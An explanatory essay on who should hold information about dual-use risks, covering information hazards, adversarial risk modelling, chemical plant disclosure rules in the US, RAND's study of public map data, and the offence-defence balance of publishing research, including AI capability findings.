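# Who should hold information about dual-use risks: the public, scientists, companies or security agencies

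## What is risk information, and what does it mean to restrict it?

Risk information is information about how likely a harm is, how it would come about, or where the defences against it are weak. Examples include flood maps, hospital infection records, and test reports on whether an AI model can help someone write malicious software. In most fields people publish it routinely, because those who know about a danger can prepare for it. But for some dangers, chiefly engineered disease, cyberattacks and the misuse of powerful AI, a full account would also help anyone who wanted to cause the harm. Scientists, companies and governments disagree about who should hold such accounts and who should judge how serious the danger is.

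Suppose a laboratory studying an animal virus finds, while looking for something else, that a modified form of the virus can infect vaccinated animals. (An Australian group working on mousepox, a disease of mice, reported roughly this kind of result in 2001.) The same might be true of a related human virus. Vaccine makers would want to know at once. Other virologists would want enough detail to check the finding and to avoid making such a virus by accident. A health ministry would need to reconsider its stockpiles, and the people who rely on the vaccine have the most at stake. One of these people may want to defeat the vaccine. The laboratory has to decide whom to tell and how much to tell each of them.

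### The basic terms

The laboratory's work is dual-use, meaning that people can use it both for good purposes and to cause serious harm. The term does not imply that the researchers intend harm. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) distinguishes the intentions of the scientists who develop a technique from those of its later users, and usually the scientists mean well but some of the users do not.

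The term information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and mistakes. Bostrom catalogues the harms but expressly declines to weigh them against the benefits of knowing, so a finding can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing.

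A threat assessment is a judgement of who might cause harm, by what means, and how likely they are to try and to succeed. The British government makes such judgements routinely. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials consider the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. For the vaccine, they would ask whether any group wants to spread a resistant virus, whether it could make one, and how exposed the population would be.

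### Why accidents and attacks differ

An adversarial risk depends on someone who chooses to cause harm and can learn from what others publish. Publishing a flood map does not change the chance of heavy rain, and residents can use the map to decide whether to move their valuables upstairs. Publishing a map of the weak points in a city's water supply can also help residents prepare, but it may change the chance that somebody attacks.

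This difference upsets the usual arithmetic. Analysts of homeland security often break risk into threat (the chance that someone attempts an attack), vulnerability (the chance that the attempt succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does), and the simplest formula multiplies them:

Risk = T × V × C

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains why the product fails when the attacker is intelligent. Attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequence are high, so T depends on V and C and changes when defenders act. In an invented example, guards at a reservoir cut the chance of a successful attack from one in two to one in ten, so by the formula they remove four-fifths of the risk. But if the attackers see the guards and switch to an unguarded reservoir nearby, the region may be nearly as exposed as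 before. The Council notes that analysts overstate what a defence achieves if they ignore such switching, and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

Adversarial risks differ from other risks because adversaries react to what defenders do and say. Accidents often come with good data while attacks do not, but some natural dangers also have hardly any usable record. The Council describes one such danger, an earthquake that breaches the old levees of the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta, lets salt water in and cuts off much of Southern California's fresh water. That risk is about as hard to calculate as many terrorist risks, but publishing an engineering paper on the levees will not make them fail sooner.

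Specialists have not agreed on how to model that reaction. The Council reports that some accept ordinary probabilities when the attack scenario is narrow enough. Others want game theory, which works out each side's best move given the other's, though in 2010 fully game-theoretic methods could not yet handle problems of realistic complexity. The Council still recommended that the department look for alternatives to fixed probabilities. The British government makes a cruder allowance by judging accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks over two. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that this is because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

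*Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* lists misdirection and deception among the methods for dealing with a known adversary. A security agency may have a use for these methods, unlike a flood agency. This difference matters for public trust because a security agency that misleads attackers through public statements also misleads its own citizens.

### Four ways in which true information can do harm

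Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. Four of his types matter most here, and a school exam is a harmless way to illustrate them.

The answer key is a data hazard because it is specific content that a pupil can use as it stands. The thought that the teacher reuses old papers is an idea hazard. It contains no answers, but it is enough for a resourceful pupil to find them. If the head teacher sends round a notice forbidding anyone to consult the old papers in the library, the notice creates an attention hazard, because the papers had been on the shelf for years and few pupils had thought to look. The older pupil who skips the reading and passes anyway is a template hazard, because others copy the example without anyone having set out instructions.

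In the vaccine case, the genetic sequence of the altered virus would be a data hazard, and the mere news that a virus can get past the vaccine would be an idea hazard. Bostrom points out that showing something is possible can encourage others to try it, so even a short, vague announcement by the laboratory may be risky.

Attention hazards are the most awkward of the four for defenders. An attacker has to search through many possible ways to do harm, and a government that announces which dangers worry it most shortens that search. Suppressing an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull and which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

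### Five levels of detail

"Should the laboratory publish?" is too coarse a question, because it could publish very different amounts. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | A vaccine that can fail | An AI model that can help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some form of the virus can infect vaccinated people | The model can help with some cyberattacks |
| Size | How likely such a virus is to appear, and how many people would fall ill | How much the model adds to what a beginner could already do |
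| Outline | In general terms, how the virus escapes immunity | Which stages of an attack the model makes easier |
| Method | The laboratory procedure | The instructions and tools that produce the harmful result |
| Capability | The virus, or its full genetic sequence | The model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run it |

Hagendorff drew up a finer scale of this sort for machine learning, which runs from an idea through partial code and detailed papers to trained models and a ready-made product. He reasons that each omitted detail raises the skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work, so fewer people can do it.

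That protection may be weakening. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what a person could already do, and found that people with limited bioscience training could perform at or above expert level on its biology tasks when using large language models. The tasks were done on a computer, and success at them does not prove that someone could succeed in a laboratory. Still, if a model can supply the steps that an author left out, an outline reveals more than it used to.

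Disclosing that a risk exists and how large it is causes comparatively little argument, even when the risk is an attack. Britain's 2026 risk register puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on the same public chart of likelihood and impact as flooding. The novice-uplift study calls its own finding an attention hazard, yet it reports the aggregate results, arguing that concealing them would hold back safeguards. It leaves out operational detail.

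Disputes are mostly about outline and method, because the same information can help both legitimate researchers and attackers. A vaccine maker cannot repair a vaccine without some idea of how it fails, and other scientists cannot properly check a result without seeing the method. The 2011 controversy over experiments with H5N1 bird flu, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites as a precedent for restricting publication, was largely about experimental detail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a similar distinction from a meeting of 22 experts on how to model AI risks. They report support for sharing the models' broad insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios, parameters and some structural components for trusted technical bodies.

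The pattern has exceptions. Some of the workshop's participants thought the numbers in a risk model could be more sensitive than its structure, which would make a risk's size harder to publish than its outline. The British government apparently sees some danger in numbers too, since its 2023 register grouped the most sensitive risks by theme and gave only their average scores. In AI, even restricting the capability itself is disputed, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The level of biological data can also depend on who or what uses it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five tiers for pathogen data, based on how much each type of data would contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model trained on it. A table of measurements that is only background reading for a biologist could contribute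 directly to such a model's abilities.

### What it means to restrict

Information can be restricted without being kept entirely secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out four options for research on AI safety. Researchers can publish everything the law allows, publish with the dangerous passages removed, share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or delay release until the risk has fallen while announcing now that the material exists and why they are withholding it. Sharing with vetted users on set conditions is usually called managed access. *BioTIER* (2026) applies this idea to AI models' answers about biology. Under its scheme, everyone gets answers to ordinary questions, verified researchers also get general methods of virus engineering, and almost nobody gets the most dangerous material. In the strictest form of restriction,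 scientists or funders decide not to produce the knowledge at all.

Navaie's most useful distinction is between openness about evidence and openness about capability. He gives the example of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. Outsiders can then examine the claim that a drug is safe without being able to make it. The comparison works less well where the method is itself the evidence, as it may be for the virologist who wants to know whether the vaccine result is real.

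The reasons for withholding information also vary. Dowden (2023), then deputy prime minister, said in his *Foreword* to that year's British register that the government had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security and commercial confidentiality. Only the first has to do with attackers. Readers cannot tell which reason explains an omission unless someone tells them.

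### Three questions inside "democratising"

Proposals to "democratise" risk treat three questions as one: who bears the risk, who may see the evidence, and who decides what to do. Hagendorff uses the word differently, to mean the spread of machine-learning tools to more people, which concerns capability and has little to do with voting or scrutiny.

Flooding shows that people who bear a risk can be unable to act on what they know, even when none of the information about it is secret. According to the guide to the 2026 register, 6.3 million properties in England are at risk. Tenants bear that risk along with owners, but they often have no right to fit door barriers or move power sockets higher up the wall. Those decisions still rest with the landlord, despite wider access to evidence.

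Access to evidence about attacks is also uneven. The public National Risk Register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, says the classified assessment is for central government and the local bodies that plan for emergencies, although almost anyone in the country could be a victim of the attacks it covers. Government departments judge how likely and how severe each risk is, and experts from universities, charities and industry challenge their work. Outside experts may therefore contribute to the assessment without having the final say, while most of the people exposed to the attacks have no part in it.

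In the reverse arrangement, a parliament could vote to ban a line of research after hearing only that the risk exists and roughly how large it is, while only a handful of specialists know the method. More people would take part in the decision, but few would see the detailed evidence. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop, broad participation can make a process more legitimate, but it is also likely to make agreement harder and give interested parties more room to apply pressure. A small specialist body may work faster but struggle to win trust, or even to obtain the information it needs.

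Rules about what may stay secret also don't determine who applies them. Navaie treats this as a separate problem, and warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective opacity. He proposes a committee that includes outsiders, gives its reasons in writing and signs a public record of each restriction. The vaccine laboratory would need something like it even if everyone agreed that the method should stay private, because someone would still have to decide which virologists count as trusted and when to end the restriction.

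## Why should people exposed to a risk be allowed to see and judge it?

Across the United States, refineries, water works, food plants and warehouses hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals, often close to homes. A bad leak could kill people living nearby. The company knows what it stores and how a tank might fail, but the neighbours may not know the tank exists. Four arguments support telling them more or giving them a say. They start from different premises, so they support different kinds of openness.

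| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | It is wrong to put other people in serious danger without their agreement. The plant puts its neighbours in danger. | The neighbours should have a say in whether and how the plant runs. |
| Knowledge | Experts with the same training and employer tend to make the same mistakes. People with other experience catch some of them. | The assessment of the plant will be more accurate if outsiders contribute to it. |
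| Accountability | Any assessor can be wrong, and some have reasons to hide it. Nobody can correct an error they cannot find. | Somebody outside the company should be able to examine the assessment. |
| Protection | What residents do in the first minutes of a leak affects how many survive. They do better if they know beforehand what may happen. | Residents should hear about the danger before an accident. |

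### Consent when the danger spreads

The first premise of the consent argument is too strong, because if every neighbour had to agree, a single resident could close any plant, laboratory or airport. Defenders of the argument usually ask instead for a collective decision, such as a vote or a planning hearing, in which a resident may lose. Somebody then has to decide who gets a say. For a chemical plant, that is roughly the people who live nearby, but for an engineered virus it would be everyone in the world, and there is no system for holding a worldwide vote.

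The German sociologist Ulrich Beck gave a well-known reason for sharing information about risks widely. In *Risk Society* (1986), he argued that modern industry produces dangers, such as radioactive fallout and poisons in food, that cross class and national boundaries. "Poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic," he wrote. He thought that many modern harms would eventually reach the people who had profited from causing them. He also pointed out that people can't see or smell many of these dangers, so they depend on experts even to learn that they have been exposed. Whoever controls the measurements therefore has considerable political power.

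The usual objection is that exposure remains unequal. A family with money can move away from the refinery, and a poorer family may move in because the rent is low. Beck conceded much of this, writing that risks tend to collect at the bottom of society as wealth collects at the top. Unequal exposure weakens the idea that a national majority can consent on behalf of a plant's neighbours, but it doesn't defeat the consent argument. If the officials who approve the plant live twenty miles away, the neighbours have more reason to demand a say than if everyone shared the danger equally.

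### Whose values define a catastrophe?

The same problem arises on the largest scale in existential risk studies, a small academic field that examines how humanity might die out or suffer some other irreversible disaster. Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* while working at two of its research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that the field rests on the values of a small and unusual group, although its scholars increasingly advise governments on dangers to everybody. They restated the case in a book chapter with the same title (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

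Cremer and Kemp call this group's outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (people should use technology to move beyond their present biology), total utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (effects on the very distant future should often decide what people do now). They think that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 members who replied were men. Neither survey measured what the general public believes, and Cremer and Kemp accept that the share of people who would agree with transhumanism is unknown.

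Values affect what the field counts as a disaster. Bostrom, who coined "information hazard", also wrote the field's standard definitions of existential risk, which include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Those definitions cover both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology. A minister who reads only that the risk of existential catastrophe is one in six cannot tell which of these outcomes the number covers, and most voters would probably want to know.

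Cremer and Kemp want to democratise the study of existential risk by bringing more kinds of people into the research and giving citizens power over its recommendations. They give three reasons. First, the future of the species is a communal matter, so anyone who excludes a view needs a good argument for doing so. Second, varied groups judge better. Third, voters restrain extreme proposals because they would bear the consequences. Experts would still do the research, but Cremer and Kemp want a more varied set of researchers, surveys, and assemblies of ordinary citizens that would deliberate on policies before governments adopt them.

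Their claim about better judgement draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model to show that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. Averaging guesses is a simpler case that shows how this can happen. Suppose the true chance of a serious leak over a plant's lifetime is 10 per cent. Three engineers who trained together guess 4, 5 and 6 per cent, which average 5. A chemist, a nurse and a retired plant worker guess 3, 9 and 21, which average 11. Members of the mixed group miss by 6.3 points on average and the engineers by 5, but the mixed group's average guess is off by only 1 point because its high and low errors largely cancel out.

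The mixed group loses this advantage if its members all err in the same direction. If a frightening film adds 10 points to each of their guesses, the group's average rises to 21 per cent and the engineers are closer. Critics of Cremer and Kemp make this objection about voters in general. When voters share a bias, a body that does not answer directly to them may decide better, and independent central banks are the usual example.

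Other critics expect that a representative assembly of the world's citizens would spend less than today's funders on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and that groups seeking agreement rarely back neglected or risky projects. Defenders reply that this assumes the present funders have chosen correctly, which is the point in dispute. Neither side has much evidence about what such an assembly would do. Cremer and Kemp point to citizens' assemblies on climate change, whose members recommended far-reaching policies after studying the subject. That is encouraging, but climate scientists publish their evidence, while an assembly on engineered viruses might have to decide without seeing some of the most important material.

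### When a risk becomes a security matter

Cremer and Kemp also warn that once governments accept that a danger threatens everyone, they may claim emergency powers and keep more secrets. Political scientists use the word securitisation for moving an issue from ordinary politics into national security, where officials can do both more easily. Cremer and Kemp call the habit of answering disaster with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". Their examples include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nuclear weapons, which left the decision to launch with one person and brought heavy secrecy to the military and intelligence services. They doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading.

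A study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that the provisions may have added to the deaths, but governments that were already coping badly may also have been more likely to use them.

Much of the warning concerns Bostrom's own work. In a 2019 paper, he discussed near-total surveillance, including wearable cameras and microphones that officials would monitor, as a possible way to protect civilisation if some new technology made mass destruction easy. Cremer and Kemp fear that would-be autocrats could use the proposal even without such a technology, and they see little evidence that surveillance on this scale would be necessary or would work.

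The Patriot Act is an awkward example for Cremer and Kemp, however. An elected Congress passed it with only one senator voting against, so the ordinary democratic process did little to restrain it. Cremer and Kemp can answer that they want careful deliberation, and 45 days left little time for that. But emergencies seldom leave much time, which is a reason to settle the limits of secrecy and emergency power in advance.

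*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) extends the criticism to the idea of protecting humanity as a whole. It responds to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who proposed in 2020 that governments treat human survival as a security goal, much as states treat their own survival. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with making explicit what others had assumed, but caution that the idea of a single "humanity" hides large differences in who faces extreme risks and who produces them. Threats are direct and close, while risks may be distant and uncertain, so they see no obvious limit to a security policy that covers every risk. They also fear that, in practice, a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states would speak for humanity.

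Sears's supporters could reply that some dangers do cross every border and that national security policy handles them badly. Hobson and Corry do not deny this, and they leave open what should replace it. Their point about unequal exposure is useful even within a single town. An agency that hides a chemical plant's accident scenarios to protect "the public" from terrorists may leave the people beside the plant less prepared for a leak.

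### Chemical plants and the right to know

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The law requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they hold, and local emergency planning committees to write a response plan, review it every year and give residents information about chemicals nearby. It is still in force, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated the hazard categories on the reporting forms in June 2026, as the National Law Review's *EPA Conforms EPCRA Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes. But residents in up to a third of the committees' districts may have no active committee to ask. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, cites a 2023 survey that found 2,554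 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

A separate programme, set up in 1996 under the Clean Air Act, requires plants with large stocks of certain chemicals to file a risk management plan with the EPA. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, in which the company assumes that its largest vessel or pipe fails, calculates how far the harm could reach, and estimates how many people live within that distance. Before the first plans were due in 1999, the EPA considered putting these scenarios on the internet. The FBI objected that a searchable national collection would help terrorists choose targets, and Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act that summer.

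The 1999 law kept the scenarios off the internet without making them secret. Anyone can read paper copies at a federal reading room, for up to ten facilities within a set period, anywhere in the country. Visitors can also read the scenario for any plant whose danger zone extends into their local planning committee's district. Companies may publish their own scenarios.

This arrangement makes sense in principle, because a neighbour needs to know about one or two plants, while an attacker choosing among thousands would want the whole list. In practice, it also makes the information hard for neighbours to get. The EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that these are generally far from the communities concerned.

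In an official assessment in 2000, the Department of Justice found that collecting data in one place helps criminals pick targets, even if each item is already public. The EPA's assessment that year found that publishing the plans would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. Both findings can be true, so the dispute has been about which should weigh more. The EPA has changed its answer with each new administration since 2017. The rules below concern hazard information other than the worst-case scenarios, which the 1999 law still covers.

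| Year | Who can get the information | Main reason the EPA gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone may ask a plant, which must answer within 45 days | Residents and emergency crews need it to protect themselves |
| 2019 | The EPA withdraws the duty to answer | The 2017 rule gave too little weight to terrorism and crime |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles may ask; most plan data also goes online | Studies found no link between disclosure and deliberate attacks |
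| 2026 (proposed) | Anyone may use an EPA website, but plants no longer have to answer requests | A website costs plants less, and limits on searching reduce the security risk |

The EPA chose six miles in 2024 because 90 per cent of the worst-case distances for toxic releases fall within that range. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, plants had until May 2027 to comply with the new information duties. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and it published its replacement in February 2026.

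Under the EPA proposal, the website would list each plant's chemicals, safety data sheets, past accidents, emergency arrangements and planned exercises. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or facility name, so someone living near a county line could easily miss a plant on the other side. The proposal would also end the duty to supply information in languages other than English, which seems hard to defend as a security measure. The EPA justifies the change by citing the cost of translation and a 2025 order making English the official language. The agency also asked for comments on taking the website offline permanently. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), reported in August that the comment period had closed and that it expected a final rule later in the year.

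Campaigners object to the proposal on grounds of protection and consent. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which tracks federal environmental information, told the EPA that the limits would put emergency crews, plant workers and neighbours at unnecessary risk. EDGI (2026) added that removals of information had made it harder for the public to comment on the rule. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* puts the number of Americans living under the threat of a chemical disaster at over 175 million. That figure comes from a campaigning organisation and measures exposure, not the likelihood of an accident.

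The EPA now says that it knows of no new data linking the release of this kind of information to more crime. One team of researchers, whose work the agency cites, documented 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. Leaving aside transport and pipelines, their database contains no terrorist attack on the process industries in North America since the 1970s. This is reassuring about the current rules, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the worst-case scenarios had been online, because the 1999 law has kept them off for most of that period. A better comparison may be the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that plants release, which the EPA says has created no additional security risk, although it doesn't include worst-case scenarios either.

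The evidence that information protects people is also indirect. The EPA cites a 2025 review of studies on preparing the public for emergencies, which found that any education beforehand improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training led to a stronger response. But people who intend to act may not do so, and teaching them how to respond to a siren is different from giving them access to a company's accident model. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that the EPA counted 147 reportable accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023. The agency takes the decline as a sign that the older rules were good enough. Accidents evidently can become rarer while the public can read accident scenarios only in reading rooms, though nobody knows whether publishing them would have sped up the decline.

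### Did public maps and data help attackers?

After the attacks of September 2001, US federal agencies removed many maps and datasets from their websites, often in a hurry and with little guidance. The US intelligence agency responsible for mapping and the US Geological Survey then asked RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, whether such information was useful to attackers. The resulting 2004 study, *Mapping the Risks*, compared what attackers would need with what the government made public.

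The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices, programmes and initiatives, across 30 agencies and departments, that published geographical information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites, and rated how useful each would be to an attacker. They then checked a sample of more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see whether the same information was available there.

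Of the 629 federal geographical datasets RAND examined, fewer than 6 per cent (37 at most) looked potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 per cent (six at most) looked both useful and hard to obtain elsewhere, and the agencies had already withdrawn or password-protected those. RAND found none that was essential to an attacker. Since the researchers deliberately chose the most suspicious datasets, the share of useful ones among all federal geographical data was presumably lower.

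An attacker can find a refinery on a commercial map or by driving past it. Planning an assault requires current details of the layout and the guards, which public federal sources seldom contain. An attacker who lacks one piece of information can also change the plan or choose another target. RAND made an exception for data that reveals a weak point few people know about, such as a critical junction in a power grid or telephone network.

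The headline of RAND's press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), fairly summarises the study's counts. But RAND said it could not rule out a special benefit to attackers, and its ratings were analysts' judgements because it could not observe what real attackers read. Some people drew stronger conclusions than the study supports. Moulton (2004), for example, wrote in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* that the report showed the removals to have been unnecessary and unproductive.

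The study also left out new sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. The Justice Department's concern about the chemical plants in 2000 was about collecting scattered public facts in one place. RAND's counts therefore do little to address that concern, although advocates of openness might like to use them that way.

RAND recommended that officials ask, in order, whether the information is useful to an attacker, whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs what everyone else loses. A national file of worst-case scenarios would probably meet the first two criteria for restriction, since it would help an attacker compare targets and is hard to assemble from other sources. The decision would then depend on the third question, on which RAND found the least evidence. In 2004 there was no accepted, comprehensive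 study of the value of public access to such information.

### How much detail does each argument require?

Consent requires a say in the decision and enough information to use it, since a vote without that information gives people very little control. A town deciding whether a plant should switch to a safer chemical needs to know that a leak could reach the school, roughly how likely that is, and what the alternatives would cost, but not which valve is weakest. In terms of the earlier example of the altered virus, the public needs to know that the danger exists, how large it is, and perhaps its bare outline.

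People don't need a vote on a risk to protect themselves from it, but they do need local, practical information. Residents need to know whether their street lies in the danger zone, what the alarm sounds like, and whether to leave or stay indoors. For chemical plants, this means disclosing part of the worst-case scenario, at least to people inside the zone, but it doesn't require a national database that anyone can search.

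Accountability requires somebody independent to see everything, including the method, and be free to object in public. That person could be an inspector, a judge or a legislator, so the details can stay restricted. The public then has to trust the checker, and earning that trust is a separate problem.

Of the four arguments, only the knowledge argument gives a strong reason to publish the detail, and only for some questions. Outsiders bring their values and their experience of living near the danger to decisions about which risks are worth taking, and for that they need only a say in the decision. But critics need to see the data and the method to check whether a technical assessment is correct. Vetted reviewers will catch some of the errors, but nobody can list in advance everyone who might catch the rest, so restricting the detail can leave errors undetected even when the reviewers are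 good.

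## Why does the argument change when an attacker may be reading?

The case for openness is easiest to make for dangers such as floods, which don't respond to what people publish. Attackers do respond, and the case for restriction goes roughly like this:

1. A full account of how a harm could come about informs attackers and defenders at the same time.
2. Nobody can undo publication. A laboratory that holds a method back can still publish it next year, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.
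3. For some harms, the account helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
4. For those harms, whoever holds the account should keep back at least the method.

The claim that publication is permanent is easy to support. *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet* (Müller, 2006) recounts how the German national railway tried in 2002 to suppress two magazine articles on sabotaging train lines. Three search engines removed their links at the railway's request. Two internet providers refused to cooperate, and the railway sued them in the Netherlands and won, but other sites were already hosting copies. Delay can also do permanent harm. If an epidemic starts while a vaccine maker is waiting to hear about a weakness in its product, publishing the finding later won't recover the lost months.

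The argument for withholding information rests mostly on the claim that publishing helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on who the attackers are and what the defenders can do, so it may be true in some fields but not others.

### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that how dangerous a piece of information is can depend on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, as in a state weapons programme, they probably already know an easily found fact or will soon work it out, so publishing it does little harm and may help defenders. Publishing the same fact can be risky when the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it alone.

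Suppose, to invent some numbers, that three expert groups each have a 90 per cent chance of working out a method alone. Publishing it raises the expected number of capable groups only from 2.7 to 3. If 200 amateurs each have a 1 per cent chance alone and a 20 per cent chance with the published paper, publication raises the expected number of capable amateurs from 2 to 40. Whether the increase among amateurs matters more depends on how much damage an amateur can do. Lewis and colleagues note that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, while one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

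Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, place the attackers who gain most from publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. How wide this zone is depends on what the author releases. Ready-made attack code extends it down to people with hardly any skill, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to quite advanced groups.

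These distinctions help answer the common objection that there is little left to protect because the information is already public. "Already public" often means only that a patient expert could assemble the information from scattered sources, and most attackers may be neither patient nor expert. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who are least affected by what researchers publish.

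Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that a rival will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, since every group in the field could say it about the others, and then all of them would publish. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. That question works well for writing a journal's rules, but it is less persuasive for a single researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week, because holding back then protects almost nothing unless the rival agrees to do the same.

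### When does publishing reduce the expected loss?

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, makes the trade-off easier to see. Attackers learn a method with probability p₀ if its discoverer keeps it secret and p₁ if the discoverer publishes it. Those who learn it use it and cause a loss L. Publication also lets defenders prepare, which cuts the loss by a share d. The expected losses are:

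Secret: p₀ × L

Public: p₁ × (1 − d) × L

Publishing lowers the expected loss only if d is greater than 1 − p₀/p₁. The table applies this condition, with L set at 1, to a software flaw that programmers can repair and to a biological method against which countermeasures are slow to arrive. The last row covers the case where defenders learn the method but attackers are no more likely to find it than before.

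| | Software flaw | Biological method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers learn it if secret (p₀) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance that attackers learn it if public (p₁) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of the loss that defenders prevent (d) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share they must prevent for publication to help | more than 0.5 | more than 0.9 |
| Expected loss if secret | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss if public | 0.1 | 0.4 |
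| Expected loss if only defenders learn it | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Publishing the software flaw cuts the expected loss to a fifth, while publishing the biological method multiplies it by eight, even though it helps defenders somewhat. In both cases, telling only the defenders works best, provided somebody can identify them, trust them and get them to act.

Secrecy can be worth keeping even though it often fails, which many people take as a reason not to bother with it. In the biological example, it would have to fail very often before publication was the better choice. Suppose the secret had an even chance of leaking, and a leak helped attackers as much as publication but did nothing for defenders. The expected loss would be 0.275, compared with 0.05 if the secret were certain to hold and 0.4 if the information were published.

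The result depends more on how much attackers already know. If they had a 45 per cent chance of finding the biological method on their own, the expected loss from secrecy would be 0.45, and publication would be slightly better. An outsider who wants to argue for publication may therefore need to know how far a hostile group has got, and usually only intelligence agencies claim to know that.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers the same quantities without using such numbers. They call the overall comparison the offence-defence balance of knowledge, meaning how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders. To judge it, they ask whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether each could use it. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to spread that defence to everyone who needs it.

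Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch (corrected code) within weeks, the patch can remove the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

In other fields, defenders may gain less from published information. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Scientists have not managed to make a vaccine for some viruses, including HIV, so knowing more about how to produce such a virus may do little for defence. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because someone who builds shelters needs to know the size of the explosion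 but gains nothing from the design of a machine for enriching uranium.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a text-generating AI model whose largest version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed access in order to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison worked, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which a software patch cannot fix. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws.

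They counted only the effects on security, however. Publication also speeds up useful science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing, and these benefits could outweigh a moderate loss of security. A negative result in the calculation above is therefore not enough to rule out publication, although the benefits would have to be very large to outweigh an eightfold rise in the danger of an epidemic.

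### Why software researchers warn the vendor first

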